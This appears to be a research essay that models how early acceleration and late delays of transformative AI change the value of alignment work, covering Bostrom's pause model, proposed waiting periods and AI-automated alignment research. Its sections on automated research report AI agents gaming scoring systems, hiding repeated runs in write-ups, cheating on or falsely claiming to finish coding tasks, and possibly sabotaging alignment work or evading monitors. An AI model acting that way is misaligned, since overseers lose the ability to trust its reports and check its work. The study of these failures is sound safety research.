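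Carlsmith also worries about a political backlash that doesn't improve safety, and about an overhang that leaves society unprepared for a sudden jump in AI. He still thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent the most dangerous AI development for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubts that restraint could last for decades. Proposals for short waits near the end of the timeline wouldn't need an agreement between countries to last as long.

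Many of these harms come from how people restrain AI, not from the extra time. If a training programme's decision not to expand delays transformative AI by a few days, nobody has to sign a treaty or inspect a laboratory. The risk that someone abuses an international enforcement system therefore doesn't belong in b when judging that programme, but it counts against a campaign for an international pause.

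The effect on rival countries matters in both cases. If the programme's recruits who go into capabilities work mostly join leading American companies, they bring transformative AI closer but also increase the American lead, unless rivals quickly copy their work. For someone who fears Chinese dominance as much as Mia does, the larger lead makes the lost days less harmful than if every country had sped up equally.

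## Why early and late years have different values

Which stretch of time an acceleration removes depends on what makes the field grow. So far the running example has taken every lost day from the end, when the field has 1,556 people. That is right if the field's size depends on the calendar date, because an acceleration at any point then leaves the field less time to grow before transformative AI arrives.

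But if people join because AI has become more impressive, the field's size follows AI progress. A breakthrough that delivers next year's AI today also brings next year's recruits forward, so the year lost is one when the field had only about 600 people. The table gives illustrative figures for this case, assuming that the acceleration is small and that recruits bring in nobody else.

| When AI progress speeds up | Researcher-years lost per year of timeline | Added researchers worth one year | Recruits needed to offset 30 days |
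|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 600 | 120 | 10 |
| Evenly over the five years | 1,003 | 201 | 17 |
| At the end | 1,556 | 311 | 26 |

If members' recruiting causes all the growth instead, the field grows with the calendar, and even an early acceleration removes 1,556 researcher-years of work per year of acceleration. Each recruit then also starts a group that does 8.4 researcher-years of work, which gives the earlier rate of 186. So for an acceleration that happens now, the rate is 120 if AI progress causes the growth and 186 if members' recruiting does. It is 311 only if the field grows with the calendar for some other reason, such as a donor raising its budget by a fixed percentage every year.

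### Better systems to study

Paul Christiano wasn't much troubled by having slightly sped up AI before 2020, partly because, he wrote, little risk-reducing activity was happening per week in 2018. If the field had 50 people then, in line with the few dozen counted in 2017, losing a week meant losing about one researcher-year. In the running example, losing a week means losing about 12 researcher-years at the start and 30 at the end.

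He also expects most effective safety work to come when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous. These systems might show the failures that worry people, such as exploiting flaws in how they are scored or pretending to share their developers' aims. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are informative enough that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

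One forum commenter thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, but that the average gap was smaller. Suppose the value of a researcher-year rises smoothly tenfold over the five years, along with AI progress. Time lost at the start is then worth 31 added researchers per year, while time lost at the end is worth 796. An even speed-up gives 235, close to the 201 in the table, because researchers recruited today will also be doing more valuable work by the end.

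In the same discussion, losing a year now and gaining half a year later breaks even if later years are twice as valuable. In the running example, growth alone makes the end 2.6 times as productive as the start, so about four and a half extra months at the end make up for a lost early year. Adding the tenfold rise in value reduces that to two weeks. These calculations assume that the field follows AI progress and that someone provides the extra time at the end.

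### Whether early progress slows later progress

According to the overhang argument, building large models early, before chips get cheaper, leaves less room for a later jump, so progress near the end is slower and time lost early can be regained. Christiano preferred a world in which training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion to one in which they cost $1 billion. If the most anyone could spend is, for illustration, $100 billion, spending could still grow tenfold in the first world and a hundredfold in the second.

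A commenter imagined that somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years before OpenAI did. Researchers would have made the easy discoveries sooner and moved on to expensive training runs, and might have reached the capabilities of the commenter's own day in 2018. The world would have had the eight years in between to respond, and safety researchers would have had them to study capable models. The commenter thought AI progress turned from net positive to net negative somewhere around GPT-3. On that view, some acceleration before 2020 was excusable, but none is today.

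The argument works only if something limits later progress, such as the supply of chips or money, and early progress uses up some of that supply without increasing it. This condition fails if, for example, ChatGPT's success attracted investment that would otherwise never have come, because that investment paid for more chips and researchers and made later progress faster. The time gained later must also be worth more than the time lost earlier, so a small gain at the end isn't enough if the field has had much less time to grow.

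Another commenter recalled that fear of a hardware overhang commonly motivated people at OpenAI in its early days, and thought in hindsight that the effect was real. The commenter guessed that it outweighed all the direct safety work that slower progress would have allowed five years earlier, but still thought the argument for going faster had been wrong, because faster progress also gave the safety community less time to grow. In the running example, reducing the overhang may make up for the 600 researcher-years lost with an early year, but not for the 1,556 lost from the end when growth follows the calendar.

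*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* predicts that the final rise to superintelligence would be slower if it came later, giving institutions more warning. This needn't contradict the overhang argument, which applies when people delay AI, not when AI arrives late because it is hard to build. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overhang can build up during a deliberate pause if chips and algorithms keep improving.

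### The case for early years

Early years matter more if research takes a long time to mature. Nate Soares thinks alignment theory needs years of serial work, so a year lost at the start delays every later step. Forethought notes that delaying some of the work useful for long timelines has drawbacks, and gives building an AI safety community in China as an example. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* discusses starting long research bets now so that AI agents can continue them in a couple of years. If that works, early research makes later research more productive, so it is worth more than what it achieves in its own year.

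Others think most early alignment work had little lasting value. In a discussion of whether the benefits of OpenAI's language models could outweigh the loss of three to seven years, one commenter argued that most alignment research before such models was a dead end. Older writing often pictured an advanced AI as something like a computer program, but language models seem to have more in common with human minds. They also gave researchers their first experimental data. On this view, more years without language models would have added little useful research.

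In a reply, one person proposed measuring preparation time, which runs from when researchers can make real progress to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If language models always appear about the same number of years before AGI, building them sooner moves both dates and leaves preparation time unchanged. They thought this was closest to the truth, because language models are useful enough to drive the development of AGI. OpenAI would then have taken little preparation time from the field and added none. It would have added time only by widening the gap between the two dates, which is what happened according to the overhang argument.

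Some early alignment research proved useful later, so calling it "mostly wasted" seems too strong. Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015, and his team showed that it worked in 2017. A language-model prototype that year didn't look promising enough to scale up, but RLHF later became a standard part of making chatbots. Some of the people who now study stronger systems also got their training by doing early work.

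A more practical objection to favouring late years is that AI companies might not slow down when those years arrive. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November interview in which Christiano argued that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. A plan that relies on extra time in the late years therefore depends on companies putting these protections in place earlier.

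Superintelligence may also be so close that there is hardly an early year left to give up. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes, and expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count (a "person-affecting" view). He leaves future generations for later work. In his model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it works, they have about 1,400, because medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately is therefore better than never launching if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. This doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable when waiting could lower it.

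The simplest version of the timing model resembles the earlier rule for when to stop waiting. In place of a background risk of 0.1% a year, it has each person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying. With r again standing for the risk of launching now and f for its yearly fall, the assumptions imply that waiting is better while

f > 0.025 × (1 − r) − 0.0007

The last term accounts for the value people place on being alive during the wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. With a background risk of 0.1%, the earlier rule gives a wait of 37 years and a risk at launch of about 1%.

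Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they do. Safety work speeds up at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work, and then slows as they run out of easy improvements. The table shows the scenario closest to the running example, with AGI five years away. The last column is this report's own calculation for a starting risk of 50%.

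| Period | Length | Fall in risk per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phase 1 | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| Phase 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 27% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| Phase 2d | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

The 3.6 months of Phase 2a remove slightly more risk than the five years before them. Losing a year of Phase 1 would raise the risk at launch from 20% to 21%, while losing the year of Phase 2b would raise it to 27%, so on these assumptions that late year is worth more than six early ones.

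In this scenario, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that developers should launch without pausing if the risk starts at 1%, pause for 3.6 months if it starts at 5%, for 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and for five years if it starts at 95%. These results also assume that future life is discounted by 3% a year, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before.

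The figure of 1.3 years is the combined length of Phases 2a and 2b, and it also appears in many of the paper's other scenarios. In the model, developers do best to stop waiting when fast safety progress ends, but how long that progress lasts is an assumption. The best length of pause also depends on the death rate. If medicine had already cut that rate to the level of healthy 20-year-olds by the start of the pause, the best pause at a 50% starting risk would be 6.3 years.

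Safety tests can also lengthen or shorten the pause. In one version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and learn about it from tests that dangerous systems often fail. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because developers can launch sooner if the results are good.

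If people could also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, the best strategy in the model would often be to skip it. With a starting risk of 50%, that means going straight to AGI and then pausing for 1.3 years, the paper's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" strategy. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but the launch would come five years sooner. Each year saved would add about 1.2 percentage points of risk, which is close to Logan Riggs's one-point threshold and far above the 0.1 points that Ryan Greenblatt would accept. With these values, acceleration before AGI is a benefit, so no added researchers are needed to offset it. At a starting risk of 80%, however, the best strategy doesn't shorten Phase 1 at all.

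A critic noted that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 5% a year, the simple version of the model recommends launching while the risk is still 32%. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone defended the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex ethics, worth studying separately. That is a fair reason to study it, but it means the recommended dates don't settle when to launch. The schedule of safety progress is easier to reuse, since someone who gives great weight to future generations can accept it and still want a much longer pause.

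### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants to slow down near the end, during what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". But he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. One of his proposals is a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

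Bostrom's pause happens once and holds back a finished AGI. Amodei's wait would be repeated for each much stronger model, and it restricts only one use of the model, so safety researchers could work with it in the meantime. If safety progress were as fast as in Phase 2a, one wait would lower a 39% risk to between 29% and 32%. But Bostrom expects progress that fast only once AGI exists, and the earlier waits would come before that.

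Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much time the proposal would gain. So did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
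|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The delay can be longer than a single wait because the waits recur, but it is shorter than their sum because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. At 311 added researchers per year of timeline, 126 days are equivalent to about 107 added researchers, and 37 days to about 32.

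Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible response is to stop the car. Lifland thinks the 14 days are worth something, partly as practice, but that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

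The proposed wait is still long enough to matter for the argument that time gained late makes up for time lost early. In the running example, 126 days at the end are worth about 537 researcher-years, nearly as much as the 600 lost with an early year. But they make up for that loss only if the early acceleration caused the wait. Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI is speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. If progress had been slower, both events and the call for a wait might simply have come later.

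## When AI systems do the alignment research

So far, the running example has counted only human researchers, but AI systems already do some alignment research. If they do most of it in the last months before transformative AI, those months could contain as much research as several earlier years. Extra time at that stage would then be worth far more than 311 added researchers per year. How much more depends on the quality of the AI systems' work.

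### Adding AI labour to the model

The simplest extension adds AI labour to the number of people:

research per year = N + qA

N is the number of human researchers. A is the AI research labour developers have, measured as the number of people who could do the same amount of work. The quality factor q is the useful alignment research each unit of this labour produces, relative to one human researcher. It is low if the work is poor, if nobody can tell whether it is right, or if developers use the AI systems for other work.

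Suppose that for the last three months of the timeline developers have AI labour equal to 10,000 researchers, all of it as useful as human alignment research (q = 1). They get 2,500 researcher-years, about as much as 600 people produce in four years. An extra year under these conditions adds 10,000 researcher-years from AI systems alone. A recruit who starts now adds five researcher-years, so the extra year is worth about 2,000 recruits. If q is 0.1, it is worth about 200. Including the work of the 1,556 people who would be in the field by then raises these rates to about 2,311 and 511.

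Crowding reduces the effect. If AI agents get in each other's way as much as people do (λ = 0.5), AI labour at q = 1 raises the exchange rate less than threefold, from 486 to about 1,360.

The high rates apply only to actions that change the length of the automated period, such as a delay near the end. A training programme that speeds up AI today mainly makes that period start sooner, so the time lost comes from the years before it, when humans do the research. The earlier rates of 120 to 311 still hold for such a programme.

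### AI labour on both sides

The same AI systems can speed up AI development, which leaves them less time to do alignment research. Suppose that people working alone would need a year to get from the first capable AI researchers to transformative AI. In that year, 1,556 people would do 1,556 researcher-years of alignment work. If AI labour makes development c times as fast, the period lasts 1/c years and contains

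(N + qA) ÷ c

researcher-years. With c = 4, the period lasts three months. At q = 1 it contains about 2,900 researcher-years, nearly twice as much as without automation. At q = 0.1 it contains about 640, so automation costs the field more than half of its research. The two effects balance at a q of about 0.47. In general, automation adds alignment research only if AI systems do more than c − 1 times as much of it as people do.

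AI development already seems to be speeding up. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably explains most of the speedup. If it explained all of the speedup, AI systems would have to do as much alignment research as the whole human field for alignment to keep pace. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

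Computing power may eventually limit both alignment and capabilities research, because agents need chips to run experiments. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that more labour has already produced roughly a twofold speed-up without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest claims about the limit. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. Alignment experiments would then compete with capabilities work for the same chips.

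AI companies decide how to divide their AI systems' labour between capabilities and alignment. If 90% goes to capabilities, q can't exceed 0.1 unless the systems left for alignment are better researchers than humans. A company can also defend capabilities work as a way to get better alignment researchers. If its current model doubles the speed of alignment research, the company can argue for building one that speeds it up tenfold, and competition makes that argument harder to resist.

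### Research with a score

AI systems do best when they can see from a score whether an idea worked. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Nine agents closed 97% of it in five more days. But the agents worked a total of 800 hours, compared with about 110 for the two researchers if they worked eight-hour days.

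The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that rate, the 2,500 researcher-years in the example would cost about $110 million, less than Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. Experiments on larger models would cost more, but cost alone wouldn't prevent automation on this scale.

The agents' methods did less well on other tasks. According to Anthropic, the best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks and 47% on coding tasks, while the second best made coding worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. That was a single early attempt, but it shows why a high score in an experiment doesn't establish a high q.

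In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task. For each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and leaking private information, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small model. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

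For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents outperformed the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers addressed, after about six hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average or the best human proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap while the human proposals averaged 20%, but the agents' best method did only about 20% better than the best human one.

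Another test came closer to how developers hope to use AI labour. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The result is impressive for a weaker model, but it covers only the ten failures that the benchmarks measure. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

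### Research without a score

AI systems have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on an AI model, and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

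The agents started with sensible hypotheses but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers found faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of the money unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written them, but a repeat of one project with a different company's model went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

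The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups hid or played down the repetition. The researchers therefore had to check every result, which takes up some of the time automation should save.

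These results are from models released by mid-2026, and newer ones are better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that task length doubled every four months in the original chart, an eightfold increase in a year, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Training has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

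Results on messier work are weaker. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at a required success rate of 80%, forecasts based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company.

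So q may be high for reducing a known kind of misbehaviour and low for choosing what to study. The slow parts then limit how much the whole project speeds up. If agents do 80% of a project a hundred times as fast and people do the other 20% at the old speed, the project goes less than five times as fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies this principle, Amdahl's law, to AI research in general. It also applies to alignment, especially if some of the remaining work must be done in sequence.

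### Errors that nobody catches

Poor alignment research can do harm as well as waste time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith discussed a plan to have AI systems do this work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, examines a similar plan, in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe and people hand over more of the research as the agents improve. The first generation can sabotage the research if it secretly works against its developers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every agent is trying to help.

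Problems arise in tasks where human judgement is unreliable. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results mean for the real system. If people train agents by rewarding work that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and may produce more research than anyone can review carefully.

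Combining the results is another problem because papers can share the same errors. Suppose that ten papers each have a one-in-three chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would all miss the flaw if it were false, the chance is at least 10%. Copies of one model share training and data, so they are more likely than human researchers to make the same mistake. If a company deploys a dangerous system because of the AI research, q is negative. At q = −0.16, AI labour equal to 10,000 researchers would cancel the work of all 1,556 people.

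Current models give some reason to worry. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, but those agents had feasible tasks. The monitor read the agents' code and reasoning, so it might miss cheating by future models that don't reveal their intentions.

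Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, both unproven. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, but they would need to understand when it does. Or they could divide a hard judgement into easier ones, though people would still need to combine uncertain answers that share the same assumptions.

### When safety is most expensive

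The value of AI labour also depends on when it becomes available. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, defines the safety tax as the investment in safety needed to avoid disaster at a given level of AI capability. The tax is highest when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. It is low for systems about as capable as people, because they would struggle to gain an independent power base or secretly run a leading AI lab. It is probably also low for very strong superintelligence, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment by then.

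Capabilities research is also most likely to outpace safety research during that middle period. Before it, people still limit how fast either kind of automation improves. After it, AI systems can probably do both kinds of research well, and the balance depends mainly on how much computing power each gets. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research but not others, and it may learn capabilities research first because that research has clearer measures of success. In the model, c could then be high while q is still low, at the time when safety work is most needed.

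Cotton-Barratt also thinks good alignment work may need a kind of philosophical skill, the ability to reason well about questions that nobody can yet test. He expects strong superintelligence to have this skill because it is useful and developers can select for it using questions whose answers they already know. Will Aldred, a reader, gave only a 30 to 40% chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent enough to avoid catastrophe unless developers worked hard to make it so. Aldred was partly discussing a different skill, since his concern included ethical questions that have no test at all.

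Cotton-Barratt calls these views tentative. If they are right, having 10,000 AI alignment researchers before the dangerous middle period would help much more than having them after it. The same goes for AI that helped governments and companies agree to a high safety tax.

### People as the bottleneck

In the formula N + qA, people and AI systems substitute for each other, so a recruit adds the same amount of research no matter how much AI labour there is. This changes if AI research is useful only after a person has chosen its direction and checked the result. Suppose one person can direct and check the work of four AI researchers. The 1,556 people can then use only about 6,200 of the 10,000 AI researchers, and another supervisor adds as much research as four researchers.

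A recruit who does ordinary research for four and three quarter years and then supervises agents for three months contributes 5.75 researcher-years instead of 5. An extra year of supervised work adds about 6,200 researcher-years, so it is worth about 1,080 recruits, less than half the 2,311 it is worth when AI systems need no supervision. If each person can supervise more agents, both the recruit and the year become more valuable, but the year gains more because the recruit supervises for only three months.

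Wen and colleagues, who have built AI systems that do alignment research, expect the main limit on the field to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. Their agents got around the rules in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, such as extracting the right answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time. Designing evaluations is also the task on which METR's staff found no AI work useful.

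Chen and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They started 30 runs from human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas didn't improve the results, so people may not need to choose methods once they have chosen a good test. The researchers still chose the failures, the tests and the rules, and checked that each test was sound.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Running experiments takes almost the same skills as capabilities research, so it will probably be automated without special effort. Working out what to measure is harder to automate because there is no clear sign of success. Cotton-Barratt therefore prioritizes human work that makes automated experiments more useful, such as defining better targets. He also thinks it is probably worth helping AI systems learn conceptual research,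 though this might contribute to dangerous technologies.

### What present researchers are worth

People draw opposite conclusions from automation about how much today's alignment researchers matter. If thousands of agents can compress months of human research into hours, as Wen and colleagues think possible in principle, today's researchers seem to matter little, because they may work for years on results that agents will later produce in days. On this view, the best use of time is to reach the automated period safely and make it longer.

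But that period may be valuable only if people have prepared for it by building tests, learning to detect cheating, and deciding which results would justify trusting the next system. Today's researchers could then matter most, because their work raises q for every AI researcher at once.

The table compares these possibilities for the running example, in which people do about 5,000 researcher-years of work over five years. The last column shows how much a recruit would have to raise q to add another five researcher-years and so double their contribution. All figures are illustrative.

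| AI labour before transformative AI | Human share of all research if q = 1 | Human share if q = 0.1 | Rise in q worth five researcher-years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 researchers for 3 months | 67% | 95% | 0.002 |
| 100,000 researchers for 3 months | 17% | 67% | 0.0002 |
| 100,000 researchers for a year | 5% | 33% | 0.00005 |

If 10,000 AI researchers work for three months, people still do most of the research even if q is 1, so today's work still matters. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 250 researcher-years, as much as 50 recruits would add in five years. If 100,000 AI researchers work for a year with q at 1, human research is a small share of the total. Over that year, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 10,000 researcher-years, twice what the human field does in five years.

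Nobody has measured how much a person can raise q, so the case for preparation is also partly a guess. If it is right, early time matters more than the size of the early field suggests. Even if an acceleration leaves the automated period just as long, it can reduce q by making developers start that period with worse tests. A programme that trains people to run experiments may also add less than one that trains the same number to design and check them, because agents are already learning to run experiments at a cost of $22 an hour.

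## Combining the parts to judge early field-building

Early field-building brought people into alignment research and, according to its critics, brought transformative AI closer. Judging it means weighing both effects in one calculation. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built the fullest published model of how effort turns into safety over time, to work out how fast funders should spend the money they had set aside for AI risk. Their model covers most of what is needed to judge field-building, but it leaves out any effect field-building has on when transformative AI arrives.

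### Money, research and influence

The model follows three stocks, meaning quantities that build up and run down. Money, M, is the capital that funders have committed to AI risk. Research, R, covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence, I, is how much control people worried about AI risk have over its development, whether through personal connections or through laws. If funders spend x million dollars a year on research and y million on influence, Cook's best guesses give these equations:

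dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Unspent money grows at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5%. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling research spending produces 1.23 times as much new research. Each year, 3% of existing research goes out of date. Influence has even lower returns to spending and fades by a quarter each year, though existing influence makes further influence cheaper. The factor c falls as more people compete to influence AI companies. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2% as much.

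Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, in which each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives at a given moment, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, so a little more preparedness helps most at middling levels and hardly at all when there is very little or already plenty. S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the chance of success is 50%, and l sets how steep the curve is. Cook put the chance of success at 10% if AGI arrived immediately.

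Nobody knows the arrival date, so the model averages Q over all possible dates, using the user's own forecast p(t). It also discounts success by 2% a year, because some other catastrophe might make the work useless first:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Cook's program then searches for the spending schedule that makes U as large as possible.

### What more money buys

Funders start with $4 billion, and the best schedule gives a discounted chance of success of 0.317. An extra $400 million (10%) raises that chance by 1.5 percentage points, to 0.332. Starting with $2 billion gives 0.219, and starting with $40 billion gives 0.668.

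The $4 billion figure was soon out of date. Cook based it on about 15% of the wealth of donors linked to effective altruism, and more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model came out.

Cook and Corlouer recommend spending between 5% and 35% of the capital each year this decade, compared with at most 3% at the time. The highest rate applies if AGI is likely by about 2030 and the lowest if it is likely to take until about 2050, with safety being hard in both cases. In most cases the best schedule does 5 to 15% better than spending only the investment returns. Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges and found that the best fixed rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

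The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model's recommendation to spend faster is more convincing than any particular percentage because it also holds across random draws of the inputs, but Cook chose the ranges for those draws.

A second version of the model represents field-building more closely. It has a stock of people, skills and trust that grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% eventually. The community can keep building this stock or use some of it up on work that helps immediately. If AGI probably won't arrive until 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses up no more than about 3% a year in the early period and lets the rest grow. This seems to strongly support building the field first, but the model assumes that growth never brings AGI closer, so it leaves out the main objection to early field-building.

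### Trammell's corrections

The economist Philip Trammell thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but he thought mistakes in the model made its numbers unreliable. One mistake involves the "fire alarm", when funders learn that AGI is close and can quickly spend part of their remaining money. The exponent on research spending is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, because Cook expected last-minute spending to buy little research. Trammell noticed that the comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money.

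Whether early or late spending looks more productive depends on the unit of money used in the two formulas. Suppose funders spend $800 million a year on research. In millions of dollars, the formulas give 800^0.3 = 7.4 before the alarm and 800^0.05 = 1.4 after it, so early spending looks about five times as productive. In billions, they give 0.8^0.3 = 0.94 and 0.8^0.05 = 0.99, so late spending looks slightly better.

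Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the effect at least runs in the intended direction when amounts are in millions. Cook proposed fixing the problem by using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the late returns by a constant, so that a change of unit would affect both periods equally. Cook later reported not having computed the results with a corrected approach. The main spending recommendations still hold despite this criticism, but the finding that a six-month alarm raises the chance of success by 36% does not, because its size depends on measuring money in millions.

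Trammell's other criticism is that the model has only one funder, and nobody else reacts to what that funder does. If there are several funders, or if AI companies respond to their spending, the problem becomes a game between them and is much harder to solve.

Cook called this a fair point but thought that a single funder was a good enough approximation, because people working on AI risk share a goal. Cook also guessed that much of their work doesn't change what AI companies do, and was "pretty sure" that it wasn't leading the companies to put more effort into capabilities. Critics of early field-building believe that it does lead them to do so, and they see this reaction, which Cook left out, as the most important part of the problem.

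### Linking spending to the arrival date

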